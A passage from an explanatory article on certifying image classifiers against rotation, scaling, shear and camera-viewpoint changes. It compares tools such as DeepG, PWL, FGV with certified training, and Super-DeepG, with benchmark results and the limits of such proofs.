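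Rotation is much harder, because each original pixel affects a given output pixel only over a narrow range of angles. On the same network, a single pass certified an average of 0.008°. Mohapatra and colleagues estimated that proving each piece of the range separately would have required about 40,000 pieces. They instead used pieces of 0.5°, each divided into 100 parts that shared one set of linear bounds for the network. This raised the average to 10.65°, although grid search found no errors before 30.81°. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the figures were 43.33° and 48.00°. All these tests used one randomly chosen wrong label per image, so certificates against every wrong label would be smaller.

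### Bent bounds or smaller pieces

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) improves on DeepG with PWL, a method that fits the bounds more closely by using two lines for each. If a pixel brightens and then darkens as a bright edge passes over it, one upper line can follow the rise and another the fall, where a single line would leave a large gap. PWL passes the bounds to VENUS, a verifier that treats each ReLU as either on or off and searches the possible combinations. VENUS is more exact than DeepPoly but slow.

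When the range was not split into pieces, the second line made a large difference on a small convolutional MNIST network. For rotations of up to 10°, Batten and colleagues certified 48% of 50 digits with two lines and 20% with one. On DeepG's benchmarks, which do split the range, most of the gain came from the verifier. For 30° rotations on MNIST, replacing DeepPoly with VENUS raised the certified share of correctly classified digits from 87.8% to 90.8%, and adding the second line raised it to 92.9%. For the rotation and shear on CIFAR-10, the same two changes raised the share from 54.2% to 65.0% and then to 66.0%.

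*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) returns to a fixed range for each pixel but divides the angles into tiny intervals. A pixel hardly varies within each interval, so even a fixed range is tight. Their Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) runs on a graphics processor (GPU). It calculates the new coordinates and interpolation weights once, because these depend only on the angles, and reuses them for every picture in a batch. Typically, more than 99% of the weights are zero, and FGV skips them.

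FGV is fast enough to use during training. Certified geometric training (CGT) draws a random angle θ for each batch and minimises

κ · L(f(xθ), y) + (1 − κ) · L(f̂(x[θ−ν, θ+ν]), y).

Here xθ is the image rotated by θ, and x[θ−ν, θ+ν] gives the range of each pixel's values over angles within ν of θ. The function f̂ returns the worst-case scores allowed by interval bound propagation. The weight κ sets the balance between ordinary accuracy and provable robustness. Because the angle changes from batch to batch, training gradually covers the whole range of angles.

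Yang and colleagues ran certification on all 10,000 test images, where earlier studies had used 100 or 200. For the combination of four changes on MNIST, they certified 92.6% of images, while DeepG certified 34% of 100 images on its own network. On CIFAR-10 with rotations of ±10°, the certified shares were about equal (63.2% and 65%), but the CGT network was more accurate on unaltered images (80.5% against 71.2%).

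A network trained with CGT to predict a car's steering angle from a road picture had an average error of 5.36°. Across all rotations within ±2°, its predictions provably stayed within a band averaging 5.43° wide. A network trained with dropout, a common training aid, had a smaller average error of 4.85°, but its computed band was 178° wide, too wide to be a useful guarantee.

### Super-DeepG

FGV depends on CGT because interval arithmetic inside the network gives bounds that are too loose unless the network has been trained to keep them tight. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) aimed to combine FGV's speed with DeepG's precision. Their tool, Super-DeepG, keeps the three steps but uses different methods for the two slow ones.

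DeepG solves a separate linear program for every pixel. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues observed that the best lower line must touch at least one sample, since otherwise raising it slightly would reduce every gap. Super-DeepG therefore uses a short formula to find the best slope through each sample, then keeps the best line. For the final shift, it evaluates the residual on one evenly spaced grid instead of repeatedly splitting the worst piece. A GPU can do both calculations for all pixels at once.

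The table compares the tools on the small convolutional networks from the two earlier studies. The DeepG networks were trained adversarially and with rotated images. The DeepG tests used the first 100 test images, and the CGT tests used 10,000. Times are in seconds per image.

| Network | Tool | MNIST ±30°, certified (%) | Time | CIFAR-10 ±10°, certified (%) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG's | DeepG | 98 | 210.72 | 65 | 2389.70 |
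| DeepG's | Super-DeepG | 98 | 0.40 | 65 | 7.58 |
| DeepG's | FGV | 70 | 2.81 | 23 | 44.40 |
| CGT | FGV | 94.2 | 0.0020 | 63.2 | 1.04 |
| CGT | Super-DeepG | 94.3 | 0.17 | 63.1 | 0.97 |

DeepG's networks correctly classified 98 of the 100 unaltered digits and 74 of the 100 unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. Super-DeepG certified all 98 of those digits and 65 of those 74 pictures. Balunović and colleagues reported the same CIFAR-10 result as 87.8%, which is the share of correctly classified pictures that were certified. As a share of all 100 pictures, it is 65%, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points because the sample is so small.

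The speed-ups of 526 and 315 times in these runs come partly from differences in hardware and settings. Super-DeepG ran on a GPU, while DeepG, which has no GPU version, ran on a 20-core processor. Yang and colleagues had measured DeepG at 78 seconds per image for the same 65% on CIFAR-10. With only ten sampled angles per piece, Super-DeepG took 1.90 seconds and certified as many images.

On DeepG's networks, using smaller pieces eventually stopped improving FGV's results. On CIFAR-10, making the pieces another ten times smaller raised the time to 443 seconds but left the certified share at 23%. On networks trained for FGV, it was far faster than Super-DeepG on MNIST and about as fast on CIFAR-10, where it needed 100,000 pieces to cover the range and Super-DeepG needed 1,600.

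Using smaller pieces also improved certification more than PWL's piecewise-linear bounds did. With pieces of 6° on MNIST, Super-DeepG certified 86% of the digits, fewer than the 91% reported for PWL. With pieces of 1°, it certified all 98 digits that the network classified correctly. The comparison is uncertain because Batten and colleagues describe ten pieces of 3°, which would cover only half of the ±30° range that Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues assume.

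They also tested a seven-layer network on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The network had no geometric training and classified 59 of the first 100 unaltered images correctly. For rotations of ±5°, Super-DeepG certified 18% in 3.73 seconds per image, while FGV certified 10% in about 10 seconds and ran out of memory with smaller pieces. Super-DeepG certified 36% for scaling of ±2% and 48% for shear of ±2%, compared with 35% and 47% for FGV, and was about three times as fast. Yang and colleagues' own seven-layer network had 13.1% certified accuracy for rotations of ±5°, but only 26.0% accuracy on unaltered images.

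For rotations of ±10° on CIFAR-10, the smoothing method TSS certified a larger share of images than any tool in the table, and it also works on ImageNet. The networks differ, so these figures don't show which method is better, but deterministic proofs have not shown an advantage in certified accuracy. Their guarantees are certain, and the classifier runs only once per picture.

### Moving cameras and moving objects

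Rotation, scaling and shear keep parallel lines parallel, whereas a change of camera viewpoint makes them converge. For a flat object such as a road sign, a 3 × 3 matrix called a homography describes the change exactly. To find where a pixel came from, the program multiplies its coordinates by the inverse matrix and divides by the third number in the result, which accounts for depth:

(u0, v0) = (h1/h3, h2/h3).

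Dividing by h3 could break the proof, because the position jumps where h3 is zero and no Lipschitz constant exists there. Durand and colleagues calculated that when the camera turns sideways, h3 reaches zero only beyond about 72°, far outside the range they tested. They could then extend PWL with new formulas for the rate of change.

The table gives the percentage of images certified for standard benchmark networks, out of 100 tested per dataset. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs.

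| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, up to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Tilt up or down, up to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Turn sideways, up to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |

Durand and colleagues describe the networks as highly vulnerable, but a missing certificate is weaker evidence of vulnerability than a successful attack. The computed region contains images that no camera would take, and the verifier ran out of time on 178 of the 600 GTSRB tests, which also included three kinds of sideways, vertical or forward movement. On MNIST, the certified share for sideways turns fell from 76% at 1° to 25% at 5° and zero at 10°. Some of that decline may come from the method, because they did not split the range into smaller pieces, which had helped considerably with ordinary rotation.

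For a pilot-assistance network that detects whether the runway is visible, certification succeeded on 16% of images for camera movements of 10 cm and on 1% for rotations of 1°. The proof assumes a flat scene, a known lens and an unobstructed view, so it does not cover ViewFool's attacks on three-dimensional objects.

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) applies DeepG to networks that control a machine directly from images. One example, Acrobot, is an arm with two links that turn by different angles, so no single rotation describes the whole image. The program cuts out each link, computes DeepG's linear bounds for each one, and combines them into bounds on the full image. It then bounds the controller's action and uses the equations of motion to bound the machine's next state. Repeating the calculation gives a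 box that must contain every state the machine can reach.

Bounding a 100 × 100 pixel colour image took 4 to 26 seconds per time step. The boxes remained useful for several steps but grew looser at each one, especially for Acrobot's second link. The method also needs the machine's true state and a scene that divides neatly into parts, so it suits simulators better than real cameras.

### Changes outside the verified set

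A certificate of this kind covers one transformation, computed by one exact rule. Semantify-NN weights neighbouring pixels by their straight-line distance, while DeepG uses bilinear interpolation, so their certificates for the same angle apply to slightly different images. The way empty corners are filled also affects how many images can be certified. For sideways camera turns of up to 2.5° on CIFAR-10, Durand and colleagues certified 34% of images with black filling and 42% when they repeated the edge pixels. Even saving an image in an ordinary file rounds each pixel value, changing it by up to 0.002.

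The number of parameters must also stay small. If the program divides each parameter's range into 250 parts, it has 250 cells to check for a rotation, 62,500 for a shift in two directions and about 15.6 million for three parameters. A stAdv warp has 2,048 displacements, and dividing the range of each into just two parts would give 2^2048 cells.

Rotating a picture by 5° and then adding pixel noise or shifting the hue generally produces an image outside the verified set, so the certificate no longer applies. Separate certificates for rotation and hue do not help, because neither covers a picture with both changes. The bounds do happen to cover some small extra changes. In the one-pixel example, the value at 10° is 0.3 and the lower bound is 0.24, so an attacker could darken that pixel by 0.06 without leaving the verified set. But every pixel would have to stay within its own bounds for the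 same angle, and some bounds may leave almost no room. Tighter bounds cover fewer of these extra changes.

A defender can include the extra change in the proof. To cover noise of up to 0.03 per pixel, the program would move every lower line down by 0.03 and every upper line up by 0.03, widening the band in the example from 0.22 to 0.28. Brightness and contrast can be added as further parameters, as in DeepG's combined tests. Either extension enlarges the region over which the network must give one label, so fewer images will pass. The defender must also specify the change in advance, which is impossible for an attack nobody has thought of yet.
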